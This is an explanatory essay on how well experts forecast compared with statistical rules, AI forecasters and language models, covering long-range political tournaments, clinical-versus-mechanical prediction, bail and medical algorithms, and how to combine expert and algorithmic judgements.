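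Nuclear proliferation seems to have regular causes. To build a bomb, a government needs the technology, the money and a motive, and it has to withstand foreign pressure. Someone who understands these conditions can apply them to both Pakistan and Brazil. Borders change in many different ways, and a specialist in Canadian separatism may know little about Ethiopia. But Treisman offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new cases. Tetlock and colleagues propose a follow-up tournament from 2024 to 2049, in which some forecasters would receive a checklist of the conditions for building a bomb. If the specialists did better because proliferation has regular causes, the checklist should help non-specialists forecast proliferation but do little for their forecasts of border changes.

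The proliferation specialists had probably learned how weapons programmes work and what stops them. They can't have learned from the results of their own 25-year forecasts, because few countries build nuclear weapons and a career is hardly long enough to check two such forecasts. That knowledge resembles task information, which helped learners more than outcome feedback did in the experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected. Kahneman and Klein's requirement of rapid feedback applies to intuition, and someone with time to reason may not need such feedback if others have already worked out the causes.

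Some of the remaining error came from arithmetic. If an event has the same probability *f* in each of *T* periods, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 20% chance every five years therefore has a 36% chance of happening within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. Most people who began with 10% or more did not raise their later forecasts as much as the formula implies. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. A forecaster can make this correction without learning more about the country, though a risk that changes over time would need a different calculation.

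### Is long-range political forecasting impossible?

Kahneman and Klein wrote in 2009 that large-scale historical developments are too complex to forecast over the long term, and that "the task is simply impossible". The tournaments that began two years later don't contradict this claim, because forecasting whether a president will still be in office in six months is a different task from forecasting how a century will turn out.

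The 25-year study conflicts with that claim more directly. Specialists comfortably beat the uniform forecast on nuclear weapons. On borders, specialists and non-specialists did equally well, and both beat the uniform forecast, even over 25 years. The border result also weakens Kahneman and Klein's inference from the experts' failure to outdo non-experts. A tie between the two groups suggests that expertise added nothing, but only a comparison with guessing or a base rate can suggest that there was nothing to predict.

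Kahneman and Klein could reply that Tetlock and colleagues picked easy subjects. Pakistan and North Korea already had weapons programmes in 1997, so forecasting that they would test a bomb was much easier than forecasting a revolution. Tetlock and colleagues largely agree. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, describe the years covered as placid, and call the study a proof of concept.

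The evidence supports a more limited claim than Kahneman and Klein's: some slow changes are partly predictable decades ahead, while forecasts of most fast-moving political events seem to lose much of their value within a few years. Nobody knows how many important events are partly predictable decades ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that most arguments on either side are anecdotal, because a properly designed experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result.

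### Economists and social scientists

Economic forecasts can be checked against much better records than political forecasts, because statistical offices publish growth figures every quarter. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with the results in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters generally recognised that a recession year would be different from other years, but they greatly underestimated how bad it would be until the year was almost over. Private-sector and official forecasters made nearly identical errors.

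Regular feedback therefore didn't enable economists to foresee recessions. An economist may issue hundreds of forecasts in a career, but any one country has few recessions, so economists mostly learn what happens in ordinary years. The two groups' similar errors also show why agreement between experts is poor evidence of accuracy. Forecasters who use the same data and revise their forecasts cautiously will miss the same recessions.

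Social scientists rarely have their forecasts checked against outcomes. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann et al., 2023) reports on tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast trends such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The teams received past data and made a forecast for each month of the coming year. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. On average, these were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as projecting the historical average, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Combining forecasts cancels some individual errors, which may have made the public's forecasts more accurate.

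Teams with scientific expertise in the subject were more accurate than others, as were those that used simpler models and relied on past data. A social scientist may be trained to explain why some people are more satisfied with their lives than others without being able to predict how average satisfaction will change next month. Here too, knowledge of the particular task was a better guide to accuracy than general professional standing.

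### Can language models forecast better than people?

Testing AI systems is another way to see how much of the error comes from the forecaster. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with people on questions about events that have not yet happened, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. Its dataset questions come from regularly updated figures, such as share prices and temperatures, while its market questions are taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets and more often require a judgement about politics or business.

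In March 2026 the institute began reporting results on a scale where always giving even odds scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on this scale, both overall and separately on dataset questions and market questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison. The comparison also covers only the models tested by then, and developers have since released stronger ones.

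Good Judgment thinks that models have built-in advantages on dataset questions, which is plausible because a model can easily look up a long series of past values and extrapolate it. The company also points out that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, and that most of these were dataset questions with short horizons. The benchmark therefore provided less evidence about forecasts of unusual events many months ahead, where experienced people might keep an advantage longest.

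For the first time, an AI system has also won a seasonal cup held by the forecasting site Metaculus. The win shows that an AI system can beat strong human competitors in a tournament. It is weaker evidence that the system forecasts better in general, because a season has a limited number of questions and the winner of any large contest has probably had some luck. Repeated high finishes would be more convincing, just as the superforecasters' second and third years were more convincing than their first.

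Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes AI forecasters as nearly as accurate as the best people and improving fast. Over the next year or two, according to the post, AI systems should level off at about the human level or slightly above it if people have nearly reached the limit of what anyone can predict. Otherwise, they should keep improving and become far more accurate than people.

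Tracking the progress of forecasting models could become one of the better tests of predictability, because it doesn't treat human failure as evidence that a task is impossible. Continued improvement would show that human forecasters had been well short of the limit of what can be predicted. A plateau would be harder to interpret. Models learn from the same news reports and public data that people read, and sometimes from people's forecasts, so both could stop improving because they lack information that somebody could still collect.

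### Experts on the future of AI

Experts who forecast AI progress judge a field that may change faster than they can gain experience of it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought specialists and superforecasters together to estimate short-term and long-term threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-term threat from AI. The two groups discussed their reasons for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

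Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a year, and the specialists know more about the technology, but neither advantage settles who is right about the distant future of AI. The proliferation study gives some reason to listen to specialists on a long-range question, while the border study gives a reason not to assume that their knowledge will help. Nobody yet knows whether forecasting AI is more like forecasting proliferation or forecasting borders.

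The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel of experts on AI progress. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Their close agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since private and official economists also agreed with one another when they missed recessions.

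Shorter-range questions provide some feedback. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts may be expecting AI to keep improving at the pace they saw in slower years, in which case they learned in what Hogarth calls a wicked environment. Their underestimates don't establish that 2050 is too late, however, because a system can do very well on a test and still be unable to do all the jobs in the institute's definition.

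## On which tasks do statistical rules beat experts?

Unlike people who forecast wars, who have few similar cases to learn from, parole boards, hospitals and universities have thousands, so a researcher can turn old cases into a rule and compare its predictions with those of the professionals. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) dates the earliest known comparison to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Burgess. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

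Paul Meehl found about 20 comparisons of experts and statistical rules for his 1954 book. In one, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students from an aptitude score, the school record, personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula that used only the aptitude score and the school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. In another, psychiatrists predicted how 343 people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The psychiatrists were correct for 45% of the patients, and a scale of 30 ratings, with weights chosen by judgement, was correct for 81%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's expectations influenced their later ratings of the outcome, which would have made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate than they were.

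Meehl counted one study in the clinicians' favour, but its statistics turned out to be inflated. Once this was corrected, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every comparison.

### What the 136 studies cover

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest collection of studies comparing the two. Grove and colleagues looked for every study in English since the 1920s of predictions about health or human behaviour that reported the accuracy of both a human judge and a mechanical method. A mechanical method is any procedure that always gives the same answer for the same information. The tasks included predicting diagnosis, response to treatment, success at work, violence and the bankruptcy of firms. The collection excludes predictions of non-human events, such as the weather and horse races.

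Of the 136 studies, 63 favoured the formula, 65 showed no real difference and eight favoured the clinician. A difference counted only if it was at least roughly as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. An earlier count by Grove and Meehl was 64, 64 and eight.

Grove and Meehl explain that the rules for including studies favoured the clinicians. In most studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. The researchers also excluded comparisons where clinicians could skip difficult cases that the formula had to judge. They had hoped to identify areas in which clinicians do better, but the eight studies where they did had nothing obvious in common. With so many studies, a few such results could easily arise by chance, helped by the clinicians'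 extra information.

However, a task could enter the collection only if somebody had recorded the outcomes and put the cues into a form a rule could use. That excludes judgements like a fire commander's sense that a burning house is too quiet. The studies show that clinicians rarely beat formulas at tasks both can do, but they can't show how many professional tasks are of that kind.

Grove and Meehl would count the 65 ties in the formula's favour because it usually costs less. That makes sense for a lender with a million applications, but less sense for a hospital that will employ the doctor anyway.

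### Why crude rules are good enough

Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts are good at choosing cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted particular features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had noted did predict survival.

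Adding works well because weak cues accumulate. Suppose someone puts *M* cues on a common scale and averages them. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the cues' separate correlations with the outcome, and *r̄* is the average correlation between one cue and another, the average correlates with the outcome at:

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

Five unrelated cues that each correlate only 0.20 with the outcome have a combined correlation of 0.45 with it. If the cues overlap, with an average correlation of 0.20 between them, the combined correlation is 0.33, still well above that of any single cue. A person who can't keep five weak cues in mind may rely on the most vivid one and achieve a correlation of only 0.20.

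Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested how much the weights matter. They made thousands of formulas whose weights were random except that every cue pointed in the right direction, and they also tried weighting all the cues equally. The table gives the correlations with the outcome. The last column is for a regression tested on cases not used to fit it.

| Task | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
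|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights beat the average judge on all four tasks. Equal weights beat regression on every task except the diagnosis of psychosis, probably because regression needs many cases to estimate weights reliably. Dawes suggests at least 15 to 20 cases per cue. The psychosis data, from Goldberg's study of clinicians, had 78 patients per cue, while the grade data had only nine students.

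The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges' 0.19 comes from an admissions committee's ratings of only 23 students, all of whom had already been admitted, so nobody knows how the committee would have compared with a formula across all applicants.

Even a rule that uses a single number can beat most experts. One study asked 43 bank loan officers to pick the 30 firms out of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. Ranking the firms by assets divided by liabilities got 80% right, and only nine officers did better. Dawes seems to have singled out this ratio after the results were known, which would make it look more accurate than it is. But the officers did worse on average even with ratios they had asked for themselves.

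*On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) compared five ways of choosing the better of two options, from a full weighting of three cues to a rule that uses only one. The rules differed less in accuracy when outcomes were noisy or the cues overlapped. Getting the weights right therefore matters least on the unpredictable tasks where people find it hardest. But the choice of rule still has some effect, because sensible rules selected different options in 8% to 30% of the cases examined.

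A complicated algorithm does not necessarily predict better either. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it is no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### What inconsistency costs

A formula also removes noise, the unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to set premiums for the same customers independently. Two underwriters' premiums for the same customer typically differed by 55% of their average, while executives had expected about 10%. If the average was $10,000, one premium would be $7,250 and the other $12,750.

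These errors don't cancel out, because the company loses customers when it charges too much and loses money when it charges too little. A formula would give the same customer the same price every time.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's audit compares the judgements of different people. A single expert's judgements also vary from day to day, which is why a model of an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert.

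### Do algorithms win at both ends?

Kahneman and Klein claim that algorithms significantly outperform people when predictability is either very low or very high. People struggle to find weak cues and use them consistently when predictability is very low. When it is very high, their errors come mainly from occasional lapses of attention. Kahneman and Klein give the automatic trains in airports as an example of a highly predictable setting.

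Low predictability alone can't give formulas a large lead over experts because it narrows the gap between good and bad judges, as the lens model shows. Formulas have a larger lead on unpredictable tasks only if people use the cues much less skilfully there. In Karelaia and Hogarth's field studies, people were less consistent where outcomes were less predictable, which gives some support for this explanation.

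A statistical rule can be worth using even when its lead over experts is small. A university dean told Dawes that an admissions formula with a correlation of 0.4 was hardly better than the committee, with 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation, compared with the committee's 4%, and asked why anyone thought the other 84% was predictable.

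The 136 studies don't show that formulas outperform experts only on very predictable or very unpredictable tasks. Kahneman and Klein describe the tasks as generally noisy or complex but don't report a measure of how predictable each one was. The formulas had some of their largest leads in predicting suicide attempts and job turnover, which fits the claim, but also in diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders. Medicine is one of the fields that Kahneman and Klein themselves call fairly predictable.

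There is less evidence about highly predictable tasks. A train driver who makes 500 stops a day and misjudges one in 10,000 will overshoot about once every 20 days. The driver's judgement is nearly perfect, but an automatic system is still preferable because it isn't subject to lapses of attention. But the temperature forecasters in the study by Stewart and colleagues did about as well as a regression on a highly predictable task. They made only a few forecasts a day, with a computer's guidance, so they probably weren't very bored. High predictability favours machines mainly when the work is also repetitive and continuous.

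Algorithms have no reliable advantage in some very uncertain settings either. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, the model and the people performed about equally well. An algorithm needs enough past cases to find weak cues, and many political and economic questions have hardly any precedents.

### Five conditions for building a rule

Kahneman and Klein accept that a sound algorithm needs more than a suitable level of predictability. They list five conditions, which two contrasting tasks illustrate.

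| Condition | Approving small personal loans | Ordering a crew out of a burning house |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the list of cues is adequate | Income and past repayments are on file | Nobody records how the fire sounds |
| A reliable, measurable outcome | The borrower repays or doesn't | If the crew leaves early, nobody may know whether it had to |
| Many similar cases | Thousands a year | Few, and often unlike one another |
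| Benefits that justify the cost | A small gain on each of many loans | A large gain, but on rare occasions |
| Little risk that changing conditions make the rule obsolete | A recession can upset it | New building materials can upset it |

Kahneman and Klein think algorithms should replace people in loan decisions, and say that algorithms have made these decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. How fair an algorithm is depends on the data it is trained on. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues from a model of résumé screening that an algorithm trained on biased decisions can remove the bias only if those decisions were inconsistent enough. Inconsistency makes recruiters less accurate, but if they sometimes accept the kind of applicant they usually reject, the data will contain some evidence of how such people perform. If their prejudice is perfectly consistent,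 the data will contain no such evidence, and the algorithm will reproduce the prejudice or make it worse.

Changing conditions are a more lasting difficulty. A lender's rule may keep approving the same people after a factory closes, while a loan officer who reads the local paper would stop. This is why Kahneman and Klein want people to monitor algorithms even where they have replaced human judgement. Dawes is less worried about long-range predictions, because he sees no reason for formulas to lose accuracy over time faster than clinicians do. He may be right about slow drift, but his argument doesn't cover a sudden change that a person would notice but that isn't reflected in the formula's inputs.

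A simple rule can help even when no outcome has been measured. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted bullets that would stop an attacker more effectively, and civil liberties groups objected that the proposed bullets caused worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which effects mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the effects equally. According to Dawes, this identified a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. The method separated the question of how much an injury should count, which it couldn't settle, from the question of what each bullet would do.

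### Bail decisions

Some decisions depend on a forecast, and others on what an action will cause. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts someone wondering whether a rain dance will end a drought with someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The second person only needs to know whether it will rain. Bail decisions are largely like the umbrella decision, because the judge has to predict what a defendant would do if released.

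Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on several years of arrests in New York City. In one simulation, using its predictions to decide whom to detain reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, because New York judges were supposed to consider only whether defendants would return.

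The researchers dealt with selective labels partly by using differences between strict and lenient judges, who received cases nearly at random. They did not need this correction to find that the judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and that 56% of those released failed to appear. If the judges had seen something reassuring about these defendants in court, far fewer should have failed to appear.

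The judges had information that the algorithm lacked, such as a defendant's manner and who had come to support him. To test whether this information helped, Kleinberg and colleagues used bootstrapping, which replaces the judges with a model of their own decisions. Decisions based on this model were better than the judges' actual ones. So the influences missing from the model, which may have included mood and the defendant's appearance, made the judges' decisions worse on average. Some judges may still have used private information well.

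Judges might also have had other goals. A judge who cares most about preventing violence will look bad if assessed on missed hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for the goals they could measure, but not for a judge who releases a defendant because she is the sole carer of a small child, which may be the right decision even if the risk is high.

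The results fit the claim that algorithms do well where people must combine weak cues consistently. But they come from a simulation, and courts would get the full benefit only if judges followed the algorithm's advice.

### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors have to decide which patients to test for a heart attack. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023) trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk, then looked at cases where doctors' testing decisions differed from what its predictions implied. They could use patients' outcomes to tell whether the doctors had made mistakes or had better knowledge.

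Doctors made mistakes in both directions. They tested many patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and these patients did not benefit. They also failed to test some high-risk patients, who went on to have serious complications or die. Financial incentives and fear of lawsuits can explain the unnecessary tests, but they can't easily explain why the same doctors order too few tests for the patients most in need.

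An untested patient might have been too frail for treatment, or the doctor might have noticed something that made a heart attack unlikely. To account for these possibilities, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts on which staff tested more people with shifts on which they tested fewer. Patients don't choose their shift based on how often its doctors order tests, so patients on different shifts should be broadly similar. The comparison confirmed the pattern of over- and undertesting.

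The doctors seemed to think about risk too simply and to give too much weight to typical symptoms, especially chest pain. This partly supports Kahneman and Klein's view that people with enough experience find the strong cues, and that formulas gain mostly by using the weak ones. But the task is somewhat predictable, and doctors may also judge badly because they often don't find out what happens to patients they send home untested, so they never learn that the absence of chest pain was misleading. Poor feedback may explain the algorithm's advantage on this task just as well as low predictability does.

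### When the machine can read the notes

All these rules depended on someone turning a case into numbers. The psychiatrists' 30 ratings and the doctors' notes on biopsies took expertise, and the formula only combined them. A general language model can read a case in words, including details that nobody would have recorded in a database. It therefore competes with the expert at choosing the cues as well as combining them.

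*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Nori, Daswani and other Microsoft researchers, compared language models with doctors at diagnosis. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that began with a short description. The model or doctor then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. A system built around OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly, compared with 20% for 21 experienced doctors from the United States and Britain, who worked on a subset of the cases.

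Those doctors could not consult colleagues, books or search engines, as they normally would with a rare disease, so the gap of 60 percentage points probably overstates the difference in practice. The journal also selects cases because they are puzzling, which favours a model trained on far more medical literature than any one doctor has read. Its advantage on these cases is little evidence of how it would compare with doctors on common illnesses such as sore throats.

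The 2025 version of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, includes a comparison that is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors diagnosed real patients from a Boston emergency department, using the same text from the patients' records at successive stages of care. Other doctors scored the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. The model did at least as well as both doctors, and its lead was clearest at the first stage, when there was least information.

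The usual defence of experts, that the data leave things out, is therefore weaker than it was against a formula with a few columns of numbers. But the Boston model used what nurses and doctors had noticed and chosen to write down. If a nurse doesn't record that an infant looks slightly grey, the model can't take account of it. The comparison tests how well a model uses the cues that clinicians collect, but doesn't show how well it would do without anyone at the bedside.

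Language models also lack some of the formula's consistency. Grove and Meehl's definition requires a mechanical method to give exactly reproducible predictions. A language model may answer differently when someone asks again or rewords the notes, so it can reintroduce the noise that formulas avoid. A hospital can measure this noise by submitting the same case several times, as the insurance company did with its underwriters. Averaging the answers would reduce the random variation but would not correct an error the model makes every time.

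## When does pairing an expert with an algorithm beat either alone?

A hospital can combine its doctors' judgements with an algorithm's in the hope that each will correct some of the other's mistakes. Researchers call it *complementarity* when the combination does better than either alone. This is a stricter test than whether the algorithm helps the doctor, because a doctor who copied a more accurate algorithm would improve but would do no better than the algorithm alone.

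### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose an algorithm and a doctor each estimate how many days a patient will spend in hospital, and neither tends to guess too high or too low overall. The algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 day and the doctor's 1.3, so their error variances (the squares of those figures) are 1.00 and 1.69. If σA and σE are the standard deviations for the algorithm and the expert, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the simple average of the two estimates has an error variance of:

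(σA² + σE² + 2ρσAσE) / 4

With a correlation of 0.2 this comes to 0.80, a fifth less than the algorithm's 1.00, even though the doctor is clearly less accurate. With a correlation of 0.8 it comes to 1.19, and the hospital would do better to ignore the doctor. Averaging works better at the lower correlation because the two sets of errors are more often in opposite directions, so more of the error cancels.

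Equal weights are rarely the best ones. The weight on the expert that makes the error variance as small as possible is:

w = (σA² − ρσAσE) / (σA² + σE² − 2ρσAσE)

The algorithm gets the remaining weight, 1 − w.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance, equal weights | Best weight on the expert | Error variance, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.67 | 37% | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 34% | 0.75 |
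| 0.5 | 1.00 | 25% | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | −7% | 1.00 |

The expert's estimate should get a positive weight only if the correlation is below σA/σE, which here is 1.0/1.3, or about 0.77. A simple average beats the algorithm only if the correlation is below about 0.50. Between those two values, the doctor's opinion helps but should count for less than half. The negative weight in the last row means the ideal estimate lies slightly further from the doctor's than the algorithm's does, but the gain is too small to matter.

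A hospital can estimate the correlation from past patients for whom it has both estimates and the actual length of stay. With 100 such patients, an estimated correlation of 0.7 will typically be off by about 0.05, accurate enough to tell whether the doctor's estimate deserves much weight.

### Why experts and algorithms make the same mistakes

The correlation between the doctor's and the algorithm's errors depends heavily on the task. Some patients stay longer because they catch an infection on the ward, which nothing known at admission could have predicted. The algorithm and the doctor both miss those extra days by the same amount. Suppose such events contribute 0.6 to each error variance and the remaining errors are uncorrelated. The correlation is then 0.6/1.3, or 0.46. If such events contribute 0.9 instead, the correlation is 0.69, the doctor's best weight falls to 11%, and the combined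 error variance is only about 1% lower than the algorithm's alone.

Low predictability limits what a pairing can achieve, just as it limits the expert or the algorithm alone. The expert can correct only the algorithm's avoidable error, and little of that remains if the algorithm already makes nearly the best possible use of the cues. High predictability doesn't guarantee a gain either, because the algorithm may already be almost perfect.

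An expert and an algorithm that rely on the same cues will also make some of the same mistakes. For example, a radiologist and an algorithm may both mistake a harmless shadow on a blurred X-ray for pneumonia. Training the algorithm on experts' past diagnoses can make this worse, because the algorithm learns the experts' mistakes along with their skill.

Pairing an expert with an algorithm can help when the expert has information that the algorithm lacks. A doctor who has talked to the patient may know that nobody is at home to look after him, and will then avoid an error that the algorithm makes. A loan officer may do the same after hearing about a factory closure that the lender's rule doesn't reflect. The expert's advantage would disappear if someone added this information to the algorithm's data.

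### Does the expert know anything the algorithm doesn't?

An expert can have useful private information and still be less accurate overall than an algorithm, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether the expert has anything to add. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a direct test. The test pairs patients whose recorded information is the same, or nearly so, and randomly swaps the doctor's decisions within some of the pairs. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the record, the swapped decisions should match the patients' outcomes about as well as the real ones.

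Suppose the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home in each of 100 pairs, and only one patient in each pair turned out to need hospital treatment. If the doctor had admitted the right patient in 65 of the pairs, private information would be a likely explanation, because choosing by coin toss would get at least 65 right only about twice in 1,000 runs through all 100 pairs.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians treating patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. When deciding whether to admit or discharge patients, the physicians seemed to use information that a standard risk score doesn't, although the score was arguably more accurate than they were. Alur and colleagues conclude that there is a case for pairing experts with an algorithm even where the algorithm easily outperforms them.

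C in the lens model also measures unmodelled knowledge, but it can be positive just because the expert uses the recorded cues nonlinearly, which a better algorithm could copy. Comparing patients with the same records rules out this explanation. A positive result still doesn't show how useful the physicians' private information is, or whether they can tell which patients they have it for. It may also show only that the hospital should record more information.

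### Four ways to combine them

The main arrangements differ in who decides how much the expert's opinion should count in a given case.

| Arrangement | How it works | Who sets the expert's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A formula combines two separate estimates | Whoever designs the formula, once for all cases |
| Advice | The expert sees the algorithm's answer before deciding | The expert, case by case |
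| Override | The algorithm's answer stands unless the expert replaces it | The expert, all or nothing |
| Routing | A rule sends each case to the algorithm or to the expert | Whoever designs the rule, all or nothing |

A fixed average gives the doctor's judgement the same 34% weight whether or not the doctor knows something decisive about the patient. The other three arrangements can do better because they vary the weight from case to case, but only if a person or a rule can tell which cases the expert is likely to get right.

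### Advice before the decision: radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose patients drawn from 324 past cases at Stanford University's hospital. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an algorithm's predictions, the patient's clinical history (notes from the treating doctor, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. Some radiologists judged the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers.

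The algorithm, CheXpert, dates from 2019, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its prediction with a radiologist's unaided judgement raised the score to 0.88, so the radiologists' judgements added useful information.

When the experts themselves combined the algorithm's predictions with their own judgement, they were no more accurate on average. Seeing the predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the algorithm's and slowed their work slightly. Seeing the clinical history, in contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

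Large effects cancel out in the average. The predictions helped when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the algorithm was unsure, and when the radiologist had been confident, usually correctly, that the condition was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' estimates:

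log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the algorithm's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the algorithm's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. Someone who made perfect use of both sources would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only the evidence that the algorithm adds to their own. In the best-fitting version of the equation, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight. In that version, they also treated the algorithm's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

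To see how the second mistake does harm, suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist has put one patient's chance at 20%, and the algorithm then gives 40%. Going from the 10% base rate to 40% multiplies the odds by six. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's figure would rise from 20% to about 32%. But if the algorithm's figure came from a shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account, it adds no new evidence, and the radiologist's figure should have stayed at 20%.

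Underweighting an algorithm's advice can't by itself make people less accurate, because they still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the advice and what they already know can, because they may move too far or the wrong way. Agarwal and colleagues used their model to sort radiologists' assessments into three groups before looking at the effect of the advice. Where the model predicted that radiologists would move the right way but not too far (25% of assessments), the advice reduced their error by 0.095. It increased their error by 0.032 where the model predicted they might move too far (52%), and by 0.042 where it predicted they would move the wrong way (23%). Weighted by group size, the average effect is close to zero.

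"Error" here means disagreement with the average opinion of five senior chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The five specialists saw the clinical history and the algorithm didn't, which made it harder for the algorithm to agree with them. The results were similar under several other definitions of the right answer. Paying radiologists for accuracy did not significantly change the effects of the advice, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

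The radiologists had seen only 50 examples of the algorithm's output before they began, and the experiment gave them little opportunity to learn when to trust it. In practice they might learn over several years, but only if they find out whether they or the algorithm was right. Instead of waiting, a hospital could ask for the radiologist's estimate first and use a formula to combine it with the algorithm's, the method that produced the 0.88.

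Advice can also change the consequences of a decision for the person making it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations from an algorithm in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results fit this idea, since a judge who releases a defendant against advice may fear more blame if the defendant offends than one who can point to a recommendation. Advice may therefore influence some decisions without changing what people believe about the case.

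### Overriding the algorithm

In his 1954 book, Paul Meehl described the best argument for letting an expert override a formula. He imagined a sociologist whose formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but who then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The sociologist should override the formula, because it has no term for broken legs, which are too rare to have appeared in the data.

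A broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive. Most reasons for overriding a formula have none of these qualities. Suppose the formula makes 100 predictions of cinema visits and 90 are right. Overriding it for the one broken leg raises the score to 91. If the sociologist also overrides ten other predictions on hunches that contain no information, about nine correct predictions become wrong and one wrong prediction becomes right, so the score falls to about 83. The value of overrides therefore depends more on whether experts can refrain from unfounded ones than on whether they can recognise a broken leg.

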